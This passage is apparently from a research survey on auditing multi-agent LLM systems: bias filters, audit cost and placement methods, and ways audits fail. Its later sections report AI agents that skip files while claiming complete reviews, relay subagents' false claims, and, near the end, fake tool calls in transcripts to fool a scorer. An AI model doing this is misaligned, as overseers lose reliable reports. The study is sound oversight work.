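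None of the four studies tested a filter that identifies and removes biased messages. The closest evidence comes from limiting how much agents read, regardless of content. Li and colleagues found that bias grew less when each agent saw only its immediate predecessor's reasoning instead of everyone's, which fits the stereotype study's results for chains. However, this limit also makes agents miss their peers' corrections.

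Giving the four agents in the chain different roles (doctor, engineer, lawyer and merchant) barely lowered the final Gini, which averaged 0.177, against 0.181 for four identical agents. Mixing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o-mini gave an amplification ratio between those of the two models on their own. Li and colleagues propose adding an agent to challenge an emerging consensus and training models with a penalty for polarisation, but they tested neither.

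### Filtering documents before agents read them

Bias can also enter through documents. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents and the model reads them before it answers. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIN-RAG*, filter these documents with three agents:

1. The first agent answers the question separately from each document.
2. The second reads the question, the document and the answer, and says "yes" or "no" to whether the document helps to answer the question and the answer follows from it.
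3. The program keeps the documents with the best scores, and the third agent answers from those, with the highest-scoring document first.

The score comes from the probabilities that the second agent's model assigns to the two words:

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}.$$

A score of 0 means "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a score of 3 means "yes" is about 20 times as likely as "no". The cut-off is the average score for that question, so it varies with the search results.

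The average is a crude cut-off. If four documents score 6, 5, 4 and 3, the average is 4.5 and the program discards the last two, although the second agent gave each at least a 95% chance of being useful. If the scores are −2, −4, −6 and −8, the program keeps the first two documents, although the agent rated both as probably useless.

This crudeness did little harm on factual questions. Chang and colleagues tested the method with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small, older models, on trivia, obscure facts and school science. Accuracy was 1.0 to 6.3 percentage points higher than with unfiltered documents. The largest gain was on science questions, where Llama rose from 55.6% to 61.9%. Llama scored 58.8% with no documents at all, so about half of that gain came from removing documents that had lowered its accuracy. Lowering the cut-off never raised accuracy by more than 0.2 points, which suggests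 that the discarded documents were seldom needed.

One good document is often enough to answer a trivia question, but deciding whether to keep a bus service may take several. The filter might score the operator's press release highly because it addresses the question directly, and give a survey of villagers' hospital visits a low score because it looks irrelevant. If most of the documents came from the operator and scored well, they would also raise the average that the survey had to beat. Chang and colleagues tested the filter on unhelpful documents, not slanted ones, so their results give little indication of how it would handle this case.

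### What should a filter remove?

Any filter relies on a definition of unbiased output, and people disagree about what that definition should be. Li and colleagues count every departure from an equal split as bias. In one of their scenarios, patients aged 50, 80 and 90 needed the same kidney, and agents running on Qwen-Max strongly favoured the 50-year-old because he would probably benefit for longer. People would disagree about whether this is age discrimination or a sensible use of a scarce organ. A filter that enforced equal chances would impose one side of that dispute, perhaps without anyone noticing.

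One reply is that the operator should write down in advance which characteristics may count in which decisions. The rule would still reflect somebody's values, but people could read it and object to it, and the auditor would have a definite standard to check against.

A filter can also silence a minority that is right. In He and colleagues' split debates, the lone dissenter was right about a quarter of the time. In the opinion experiment, agents drifted towards agreement on three topics with no fixed agents present, so an agent that refused to move could have been the least biased in the group. Cutting a dissenter's reputation score instead of deleting its messages carries a milder form of the same risk.

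A filter would be safer if it judged the evidence an agent offers rather than how far the agent's opinion is from everyone else's. It could ask a dissenter for a source and, if the source is doubtful, pass the message on with a note attached. Asking only for a new argument would not be enough, because the fixed agents in Berjawi and colleagues' experiment wrote a new justification every round.

The auditor can also test the filter with matched pairs of messages. Suppose 100 messages argue that a bus route should close because it lost 8% of its passengers, and 100 otherwise identical ones argue that it should stay open because it gained 8%. If the evidence supports every message equally well and the filter rejects 20 of the messages for closing and 5 of those for staying open, it is probably biased towards keeping routes open. Equal rejection rates would suggest that the filter is balanced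 but not that it is accurate, since it could be wrongly rejecting the same number of messages on each side.

None of the four bias studies reports how often a filter rejects a fair message. The questions in *The Social Cost of Intelligence* can't measure this, because the right answer is always "unknown" and an agent that gave that answer every time would score 100%. A better test would include questions that the text does answer, such as who got drunk, because an overcautious agent would get those wrong.

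*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* provides the closest thing to a measurement. Adding the program and the judge left accuracy roughly the same, so they don't seem to have introduced many more errors than they corrected. But overall accuracy can stay the same while errors shift from one group of students to another, so an auditor would also need the false reject rate for each group.

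## What do audits cost, and where should a limited number go?

An audit uses resources even when it finds nothing wrong, so developers have to decide how many to run and where in the flow of messages to put them.

### What an audit uses up

The most visible resource that audits use is tokens, mostly for reading. When Yang and colleagues had a judge choose between agents' answers, it read an average of 1,698 tokens per question and wrote 64. Reading adds up quickly if the auditor needs the whole history each time. In a run of ten 500-token messages, one audit at the end reads 5,000 tokens, while audits after every message read 27,500 in total.

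*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several common ways of checking one model's output, including self-criticism, voting, judges and debate. In the worst cases, a single check multiplied the response time by 28.9 and the cost by 53.2. The more expensive checks weren't reliably better, and some lowered accuracy.

Audits also add delay. In a live test by Zheng and colleagues, two small models on one computer typically took about six seconds to approve an action, or 2.4 seconds excluding the time to load them into memory. A rule inside the database took milliseconds.

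If the other agents don't wait for the auditor, its corrections may arrive too late. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) shows mathematically that late corrections can keep a group from ever settling on the truth. Suppose an agent's estimate of bus journeys is 1 million too high. Each round, an auditor tells the agent to subtract the whole error, but calculates that error from the previous round's estimate. The first correction makes the estimate right, but the auditor then reacts to the old estimate and has the agent subtract another million. The error, in millions, goes 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, and then repeats.

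Errors settle down when the corrections are small enough. For an agent that nothing else pulls towards the truth, each correction must be less than the full error if the delay is one round, less than about 62% of it for two rounds, and less than about 28% for five. An auditor could avoid this problem by sending the right figure instead of an adjustment. Itkin also ran exploratory tests on six real models, using a program to calculate the corrections, and in five of them errors varied more at the longer delay. A later test on 400 factual questions was inconclusive.

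Rejecting a message adds work, because the agent that wrote it has to redo it, and every agent that has already built on it has to redo its own part. If the rejection was a mistake, the team may do all this work and end up with a worse answer.

Whether a check is worth its price depends on how often it has something to catch. In a model by Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, a share $\mu$ of an agent's inputs is wrong, a check catches a wrong input with probability $\rho$, and the agent makes a new error of its own with probability $g$. If a wrong output costs $\lambda$, the check saves an average of

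$$\lambda(1-g)\rho\mu.$$

With $\lambda$ = £100, $g$ = 10% and $\rho$ = 60%, the check is worth up to £18.90 if 35% of inputs are wrong, but only £1.08 if 2% are.

### At the end, at every step, or in between

Auditing only the end result takes one audit, but the auditor has to find the fault in a long record, and the team may have to redo everything. Auditing every message finds faults sooner but takes many more audits.

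Anand and Singh's model shows why a long chain needs some checks along the way. If $m_t$ is the probability that the output of step $t$ is wrong, then

$$m_{t+1}=g+(1-g)(1-\rho)\,m_t.$$

With $g$ = 10% and no checks, the output is wrong 41% of the time after five steps and 93% after 25. If a check before each step catches 60% of wrong inputs, the error rate levels off at

$$\frac{g}{g+\rho-g\rho}=15.6\%,$$

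however long the chain is. Even perfect checks would leave 10%, because nobody checks the last agent's own work. These results are purely mathematical, and Anand and Singh's simulations used the same assumptions, so they confirm the algebra but not that real agents behave this way.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared the options in an experiment with a single coding agent. The agent attempted 500 software problems, running first on MiniMax-M2.7 and then on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the selective version, a small model trained from Qwen3.5-4B scored each action the agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent suggested alternatives and the small model picked one. This happened at fewer than 4% of steps. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and the cost relative to no checks.

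| Method | MiniMax, solved | MiniMax, cost | DeepSeek, solved | DeepSeek, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5 | 1.00 | 72.6 | 1.00 |
| Choosing among three finished attempts | 75.9 | 3.50 | 74.3 | 4.19 |
| Comparing actions at every step, using the agent's own model | 75.3 | 3.35 | 72.7 | 3.99 |
| Comparing actions at every step, using untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.4 | 2.26 | 72.5 | 2.03 |
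| Comparing actions at selected steps | 77.2 | 1.09 | 74.3 | 1.13 |

The selective method was far cheaper than the other three. The evidence that it solves more problems is weaker, since the gain with MiniMax was only eight or nine problems and results varied by about one percentage point between runs. Zou and colleagues also chose the cut-off for MiniMax using 202 of the same 500 problems, although they used a preset cut-off for DeepSeek. Their cost figures leave out the small model, even though it scores every step.

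Choosing among finished attempts failed mainly because the judge was poor. With MiniMax, the attempts often included a correct solution, and a perfect judge would have reached 82.2%.

The position of the checks mattered as well as their number. In a preliminary test, the agent solved 76.6% of the problems when it compared possible actions only at the steps that close out its work, about 4% of all steps, and 76.0% when it compared them at every step. Checks at regular intervals didn't work as well. However, the agent was choosing between its own possible actions, and an auditor in a team also has to consider who will use each message.

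### Placing audits by exposure

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, use the graph of messages to choose a limited number of audit points before each round. Every output gets a weight, which is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{weight}=\text{audit gap}\times\text{downstream reach}.$$

An agent's audit gap is the number of rounds since an auditor last checked it. An output's downstream reach is the number of outputs that depend on it, directly or indirectly, plus one for the output itself.

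An output's exposure is its own weight plus the weights of all the unaudited outputs that feed into it. The program traces each path back from the output and stops at the first audit point. It then adds up the exposure of every output and places an audit where it would lower this total most. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

In a chain A → B → C → D, with every audit gap equal to 1, the total exposure is 30.

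| Output | Weight | Exposure with no audits | Reduction in the total from an audit here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 0 |

An audit at A removes A's weight of 4 from the exposure of B, C and D, which lowers total exposure by 12. An audit at B removes the weights of both A and B, 7 in all, from the exposure of C and D, which lowers the total by 14. The first audit therefore goes to B. A second would go to A, where it would lower the total by another 4, compared with 2 at C.

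The best place to audit changes over time because the audit gap grows wherever no audit takes place. Suppose the program can run only one audit per round and the next round is otherwise the same. The gap is still 1 for B but 2 for the others, so an audit at A would now remove 24, compared with 22 at B.

Auditing D never removes any exposure, because no agent comes after it. But D's output may be the answer the user reads, so Wang and colleagues always audit the final agent in the last round and count this audit towards the budget.

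The auditor at B reads A's output too, so it can catch a mistake by A. If it finds one, the team redoes only the work done since the last audit point.

Wang and colleagues tested this with real models. In each team, a fifth of the agents had instructions to sabotage the task. The main tests used Qwen3-235B, with 40% of the candidate outputs audited. The table compares BRA-Audit with debate, PeerGuard's mutual checks, and TrinityGuard, which assigns its monitors in advance. AgentsNet is a set of coordination problems, such as choosing a leader, with 4 to 16 agents. BBH is a set of reasoning questions, and in the Research task the agents propose research ideas. Tokens are in thousands and cover the whole run.

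| Method | AgentsNet score | Tokens | BBH score | Tokens | Research score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteurs, no auditor | 0.816 | 26.7 | 0.920 | 5.4 | 0.897 | 23.0 |
| Saboteurs, no auditor | 0.441 | 39.5 | 0.393 | 6.8 | 0.377 | 29.1 |
| TrinityGuard | 0.763 | 55.0 | 0.860 | 8.3 | 0.808 | 37.9 |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54.5 | 0.860 | 8.2 | 0.902 | 38.5 |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65.8 | 0.887 | 10.1 | 0.908 | 47.3 |
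| Debate | 0.866 | 76.1 | 0.933 | 13.8 | 0.925 | 60.5 |

On AgentsNet, BRA-Audit brought the score back to about where it was without saboteurs. It used 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and 28% fewer than debate, but both scored higher. Debate also beat the score of the team without saboteurs, so it probably improved the honest agents' answers as well as undoing the sabotage.

BRA-Audit still used twice as many tokens as the healthy team. Some of the increase came from the saboteurs, which raised token use by almost half even without an auditor. These comparisons don't show how much BRA-Audit would add to a healthy team's token use, which an operator whose agents rarely fail would want to know.

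Wang and colleagues also tried BRA-Audit with five other models on AgentsNet. Scores ranged from 0.783 with MiniMax-2.7 to 0.855 with GPT-5, which used 76,200 tokens. They don't give those models' scores without the auditor, so it is unclear how much of the damage BRA-Audit repaired with each model.

### How many audits are enough?

Wang and colleagues varied the share of outputs they audited. The table shows the results on BBH, with tokens again in thousands. The last column is the percentage of runs without saboteurs in which the auditor raised a false alarm.

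| Share audited | Score | Tokens for audits | Tokens for redoing work | All tokens | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.860 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| 60% | 0.873 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 9.6 | not given |
| 100% | 0.893 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 11.3 | 12.0 |

More audits find faults earlier, which leaves less work to redo. Raising the audit rate from 20% to 40% added about 1,350 tokens of auditing per question and saved about 1,030 tokens of repeated work. Raising it from 40% to 100% added about 3,500 tokens and saved only 900. This second increase also produced five more right answers out of 150, while the number of runs with false alarms rose from seven to 18.

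The pattern was similar on the Research task, where auditing everything raised false alarms from 6% to 16% of healthy runs and lowered the score slightly. Raising the audit rate from 20% to 40% increased total use by 5,300 tokens, although audits and repeated work together used about as many tokens as before. The agents must have used the extra tokens on their ordinary work, but Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

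Choosing audit points at random worked reasonably well. With 40% of outputs audited, random selection scored 0.820 on BBH, with six fewer right answers than BRA-Audit. The gap was larger on the Research task, where random selection scored 0.821 and BRA-Audit scored 0.902. Both parts of the weight seem to help, since the AgentsNet score fell to 0.758 without the audit gap and to 0.793 without the downstream reach.

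The method assumes that the auditors are trustworthy. Once an auditor passes B, later auditors in that round treat B's output as sound and read only what came after it. This shortens their reading but makes a false accept more harmful. If the auditor at B fails to catch the researcher's figure of 4.2 million journeys, the auditor at D takes the resulting £2.86 as fact. All the saboteurs in the experiments were working agents, so the results don't show what a bad auditor would do.

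### First, last or best connected

BRA-Audit's weights are based on the assumption that an error matters more if more outputs depend on it. To test where errors do damage, Ro and colleagues planted a fault in one step of a workflow, reran the later steps and measured how much worse the final answer became. The faults were altered instructions, missing context and wrong outputs, in roughly the proportions an earlier study had found in real failures. The tests covered more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs.

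Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later agents often corrected errors from the middle, but no agent came after the last step to correct its errors. Steps that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable. The number of steps that directly used a step's output made little difference.

Sherlock therefore checks the last step first, then the first step, and then the middle steps with the most inputs. With two audits for the chain A → B → C → D, it would choose D and A, while BRA-Audit's exposure rule would choose B and A. (In a final round, BRA-Audit would have to choose D and would then add B.)

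The two studies used different kinds of fault, which may explain the disagreement. Ro and colleagues planted one fault at a time in workflows that ran once from start to finish, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues' saboteurs worked against the team throughout multi-round discussions, so later agents had more to correct. Neither study tested the other's rule. A developer could find out which rule works better for a particular system by planting faults in it, as Ro and colleagues did.

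With the same budget, Sherlock's placement of checks gave higher accuracy than random or even spacing. The whole system, which also chooses the type of check for each step, raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with no checks.

Sherlock also reduces the delay from checking by starting the next steps while a check runs and discarding them if the check changes the output. On most types of task, a check left the output essentially unchanged in more than 60–80% of cases, so waiting for it was usually unnecessary. If a check changes the output 20% of the time and the steps already under way cost 3p, the average waste is 0.6p. Starting early shortened the average wait for a fully checked answer by 22%, 31% and 49% on three benchmarks.

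Sherlock decides whether a change matters by measuring how much the wording of the two versions overlaps. For code and maths, this was no better than guessing at whether two answers were equivalent, so Sherlock redoes the later steps after any change in those tasks. Working ahead is also unsuitable for steps the system can't undo, such as sending an email.

### Close votes or unanimous ones

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate when it is a mistake to save audits for close votes among agents choosing an answer. The study uses exact probabilities and involves no language models.

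Nine agents answer a yes/no question. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In one case out of ten, something misleads them all, such as a faulty source, and each is then wrong either 80% or 90% of the time. A verifier can replace the majority's answer with its own, which is wrong 2% of the time.

One rule checks votes of 5–4 and 6–3, and the other checks the same number of cases at random. If the shared failure makes agents wrong 80% of the time, checking close votes leaves 7.93% of final answers wrong, compared with 9.06% for random checks. At 90%, random checks are better, leaving 9.41% wrong compared with 9.98% for checking close votes.

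Applying the model to each possible vote shows why. This table gives the percentage of majority answers that are wrong before any check.

| Vote | Agents 80% wrong in a shared failure | Agents 90% wrong in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0 | 20.8 |
| 6–3 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 7–2 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| 8–1 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| 9–0 | 10.0 | 24.3 |

At 80%, the closest votes are clearly the least reliable. At 90%, a shared failure usually produces eight or nine wrong votes, which makes near-unanimous answers less trustworthy. The 6–3 votes come mostly from ordinary disagreements, in which the majority is nearly always right. Over two-thirds of the close votes are 6–3, so most of the checks go to answers that hardly need them.

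The best rule in this model checks the kinds of vote that are most often wrong. At 90%, it checks unanimous votes first and 5–4 votes next, which leaves only 6.73% of answers wrong with the same number of checks.

Real panels may be closer to the first case. In Kohli's main test, split votes were wrong about four times as often as unanimous ones, so checking the split votes would have found more errors. A developer can find out which case applies by counting the errors at each split in a sample of votes with known answers.

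The verifier must also not be misled by the same faulty source as the agents. If it is always wrong when that source misleads them, checking every vote in the 80% case leaves 11.8% of answers wrong, slightly more than checking none (11.6%). Checking only the 5–4 votes would be better, leaving 10.4% wrong.

### Spending the same budget on different checks

Once a developer has chosen an audit point, it may be better to use one good check than several low-cost ones. Zheng and colleagues compared several options in simulated scenarios where real models proposed and checked the actions. Costs are in made-up units: 1 for a check using the same data as the agent, 3 for a check with separate data, 2 for a rule inside the target system, and 10 for a human decision. The other figures are percentages of all scenarios.

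| Policy | Unsafe actions | Goal reached safely | Sent to a human | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44.2 | 55.7 | 0 | 0 |
| One check, same data | 33.2 | 50.3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Majority of three checks, same model and data | 33.3 | 50.0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Two models must both approve, same data | 27.8 | 40.6 | 0 | 2.00 |
| One check, separate data | 16.5 | 45.6 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Rule in the target system, or a human if there is none | 6.7 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 6.10 |
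| A mixture chosen case by case | 5.7 | 45.3 | 16.6 | 3.37 |

Asking the same model three times used three times the resources of asking it once but prevented no more unsafe actions, an extreme case of the diminishing returns from correlated checks. A single check with separate data used the same resources as the three repeated checks and halved the rate of unsafe actions. All the checks also stopped some safe actions. Requiring two models to approve lowered the share of goals reached safely by 15 percentage points.

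The mixture in the last row uses a lookup table to choose a plan based on signs an operator could see in advance, such as the age of the data, whether a source seems healthy, and whether the last tool call succeeded. It safely reached almost as many goals as the check with separate data and took about a third as many unsafe actions, but cost slightly more. Part of the improvement came from sending a sixth of the cases to a human, and the simulation assumes that humans never make unsafe decisions.

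The lookup table worked less well on faults that weren't in its training data. Zheng and colleagues built a version meant to keep unsafe actions below 5% of scenarios, and the rate was 1.9% on familiar types of fault. When they left types out of the training data one at a time and tested on the missing type, the rate reached 16% for one and 26% for another. A developer would therefore need to retest the choice of checks whenever a new tool or data source could fail in a new way.

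## How do audits break down in working systems?

A well-placed audit can still fail. It may never run, the auditor may read only part of the work or misjudge it, and a correct verdict doesn't help if nobody fixes the fault. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a widely used catalogue that sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types under the headings of system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Two of the verification types, "no or incomplete verification" and "incorrect verification", describe failed audits directly.

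MAST describes fairly old systems. For the first version, human experts read runs of five open-source systems on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger set, in which a language model labeled 1,642 runs from seven systems. Two of the seven, MetaGPT and ChatDev, date from 2024 or earlier.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2% of failures and incorrect verification 9.1%. It presents these as rates from its own runs, but they may be older figures from MAST. It also reports incorrect verification in 66% to 94% of the failed runs of three newer models, which is hard to reconcile with 9.1% unless a typical failed run contained seven or more kinds of failure. Incorrect verification also appears in 14% to 50% of the successful runs, so a bad check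 doesn't always make a run fail.

### The audit never runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of which were answering research questions. They found that verification was missing or incomplete in 44 runs and incorrect in 44, with some runs showing both problems. Claude assigned these labels, and people have not yet checked a sample of them.

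Magentic-One is a team of agents directed by an orchestrator. A simple text search found that in 26 of 58 runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator and ended the team's work. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so an auditor inside the team had no chance to check it. The people who labelled these runs for an earlier dataset blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, usually the web surfer.

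Agents working alone rarely skip checking. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. After reaching a complete solution, the agents checked it 99.53% of the time. All ten ran in the same software, which may have encouraged them to check. Even so, a missing audit is one of the easier failures to prevent, because a program can call the auditor every time.

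### The auditor reads only part of the work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cited in Wang and colleagues' November paper, reports that coding agents skipped files they were asked to review in 68% of runs. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6, carried out 1,140 reviews. The tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Every set of files was small enough for the models to read in full.

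The researchers used a lenient standard. An agent got credit for a file if its tools returned a single line found only in that file. They also planted defects in the files and counted how many the agents missed.

| What the agent did | Share of reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
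| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

More than half of all reviews skipped files and included no warning to the reader. Among incomplete reviews, the share that lacked this warning ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing mathematical proofs, where defects were hardest to find. Admitting the gaps didn't improve the reviews, but it let readers know that someone still had to check the remaining files. When an agent falsely claims a complete review, readers have no reason to check again.

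In a further 1,200 reviews, the researchers either required six of the models to delegate to subagents or forbade it. Delegation increased the share of reviews that covered every file, but it did not improve the reporting of gaps. Among the delegated reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% did not disclose the gap, depending on the model. A coordinating agent can easily pass on a subagent's false claim that a review is complete. The paper cites Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model may relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

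The 68% figure comes from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so it is not an estimate for ordinary reviews. But their method of measuring coverage would work in any system that logs tool calls. A program can compare the files an auditor opened with the files it was supposed to open, without relying on the auditor's report.

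### The auditor misjudges what it reads

Wang and colleagues also cite Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which found that agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. Kraishan planted one fault per run in the tools of agents that managed files, booked travel or traded shares. Some faults produced an error message, for instance because a tool had timed out or disappeared. In other runs, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value, such as a number that was 20% to 60% too high or too low, or a list with an item missing.

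The agents noticed a smaller share of the wrong values than 59%, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable cases where nothing was wrong. If they would have reported problems at that rate whether or not a value was wrong, they noticed about 44% of the wrong values. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so newer ones may do better.

Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 received it, and its detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering noticed faults less often than the ordinary versions, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.

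An agent that reads a peer's message often has even less information to judge it by. To question the bus researcher's figure of 4.2 million, the analyst would have needed some idea of how many journeys to expect.

The agents in Luo and colleagues' study had the advantage of being able to run tests. To measure how well the agents checked their work, the researchers found the point at which each one first had a complete solution, recreated the state of the computer at that point, and ran the official tests. They could then compare the agent's verdict with the test results.

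| Measure | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Wrong solutions in which the agent found an error | 61.43% |
| Error reports that were right | 92.65% |
| Clean results that were right | 51.52% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% |

Error reports were much more trustworthy than clean results, partly because most of the first solutions were wrong. The rates imply that only about a third were correct. If 90% had been correct, fewer than half of the error reports would have been right at the same detection and false alarm rates.

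These agents were checking their own work, so the percentages don't apply directly to peers. A peer may catch more, because models often miss errors in their own output that they would notice in another's. It may also catch less if it lacks the original instructions or can't run the tests. Like an agent checking its own work, a peer can run a check and learn nothing from it. If it tests only the easy cases, it will pass a wrong solution.

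An auditor can check an answer to the wrong question. In some of the runs Wang and colleagues studied, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task, the team solved that version, and a verifier approved the solution. In other runs, the verifier approved an invented fact, or worked from the same inputs as the worker and repeated its mistake. MAST classifies all of these as incorrect verification, but the remedies differ. The verifier needed the user's original request in the first set of runs and a source in the second.

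### A technical error becomes a rejection

Auditors can also crash. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, describe how this disabled a system of agents that was searching for a mathematical proof. In the problem, two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the goal is to find what share the adversary can erase before the message becomes unrecoverable. Mathematicians have shown that the limit is between 3/5 and 2/3, but nobody knows the exact value.

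The system worked in a loop:

1. A prover agent wrote an attempt at a proof.
2. A coordinator decided whether the attempt claimed to be complete, without judging whether it was correct.
3. If it did, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it, and the system accepted it only if all three approved.
4. Another agent extracted lemmas, which are small results that a later proof can use, from both the attempts and the reviews. It stored them in a library that later provers could search.

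If a reviewer crashed, timed out or gave an unreadable response, the program recorded "not approved". This was a sensible way to keep unchecked proofs from getting through, but it made these failures look the same in the record as a reviewer's considered rejection.

Twelve attempts reached the reviewers, which produced 36 reviews. Ten of the reviews were technical failures, all from Claude. Eight contained no readable output, and two were errors in the connection to the model. Each failure affected a different attempt. Because approval had to be unanimous, failures in 28% of the reviews made approval impossible for 83% of the attempts, however good the proof was. The runs finished normally, and nothing alerted the operators to the failures.

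Unanimity magnifies technical failures even when they are rare. If each reviewer fails independently with probability $e$, the chance that at least one of $k$ reviewers blocks a correct proof for technical reasons is

$$1-(1-e)^k.$$

With three reviewers and a 5% failure rate, this is about 14%.

Relying on a single reviewer could have been worse. Gemini approved three attempts that put the limit at exactly 2/3, all of which GPT-5.4 rejected. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution to the open problem three times. No expert has judged these attempts, but GPT-5.4's objections at least gave a reason not to announce them. A majority of all three reviewers would also have rejected them. If the program had left out failed reviews, some votes could have tied one to one.

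Xu and colleagues suggest recording a technical failure as an abstention and alerting the operator. The program could then rerun the missing review instead of counting it for either side.

The system was supposed to stop provers from creating further provers more than five levels deep, but this safeguard also failed silently. The limit held when GPT-5.4 ran the provers, but the Claude provers reached a depth of eight and the Gemini provers reached 108.

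### Rejected work returns through memory

The library created a separate problem. The reviewers never approved an attempt, so every review either criticized a rejected proof or recorded a technical failure. The extracting agent still took lemmas from these reviews, and 24 of the 93 lemmas that entered the library came from them.

A statement can be correct as part of a criticism but misleading on its own. In the bus example, an auditor might write, "With 4.2 million journeys the subsidy would be £2.86 each, but the annual report gives 2.4 million." If the team's memory kept only "the subsidy is £2.86 each", the auditor's correction would help spread the error. One lemma in the proof library was that a certain equation gives *p* = 3/7. The algebra is right, but the equation may have come from an argument the reviewer was refuting.

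The extracting agent was fairly good at ignoring bad proofs. It took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of eight attempts that the researchers had a prover fabricate, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. But its rule was to keep anything a text both stated and proved, and short calculations in reviews often met that standard.

Later provers saw these lemmas. When provers queried the library, 174 of the 1,469 answers (11.8%) cited at least one lemma from a review. Nearly all of these answers went to the GPT-5.4 run. None of that run's own attempts had reached the reviewers, so the lemmas came from other runs that shared the library. Some of the lemmas were true but trivial. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the lemmas misled any provers, which would require rerunning the provers without them.

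The simplest remedy is to store nothing from reviews, but this would also discard useful corrections. Xu and colleagues also suggest labelling each statement with its origin, such as "established while refuting attempt 12", and showing that label whenever a prover retrieves the statement.

### The auditor finds a fault and nobody repairs it

The terminal agents repaired about half of the errors they correctly detected. The best of the ten repaired 76% and the worst 24%. At the average detection and repair rates, checking corrected roughly 30% of wrong solutions. This was still worthwhile, since accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

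Repair can be harder when the auditor is a peer, because the agent that wrote the output has to understand the objection and accept it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists ignored corrections among the causes of failure in agents' discussions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that can't see each other's private information, has a separate failure type called "detection without consequence". The closest type in MAST is incorrect verification, although the auditor may have been right.

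In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

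In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for example, often noticed that the team was stuck in a loop. It then wrote a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. Going back to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the mistake was in the plan or the instructions, so the team would have repeated it.

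No response in the 95 runs fully removed the error, but this is weak evidence of how often repairs succeed. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and recorded the fault that led to each failure, so a run in which the team fully repaired its fault and succeeded would not have been in the sample. Luo and colleagues' 49.36% is a better guide because their sample included successful runs.

### The agent under audit writes what the auditor reads

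An auditor usually learns about an agent's work from text the agent wrote, so the agent can influence the verdict. Huang and colleagues showed this with a code comment that falsely described a bug as fixed. Some agents also tamper with the evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and experimented with altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. Other agents may also cooperate with a misbehaving agent instead of reporting it.

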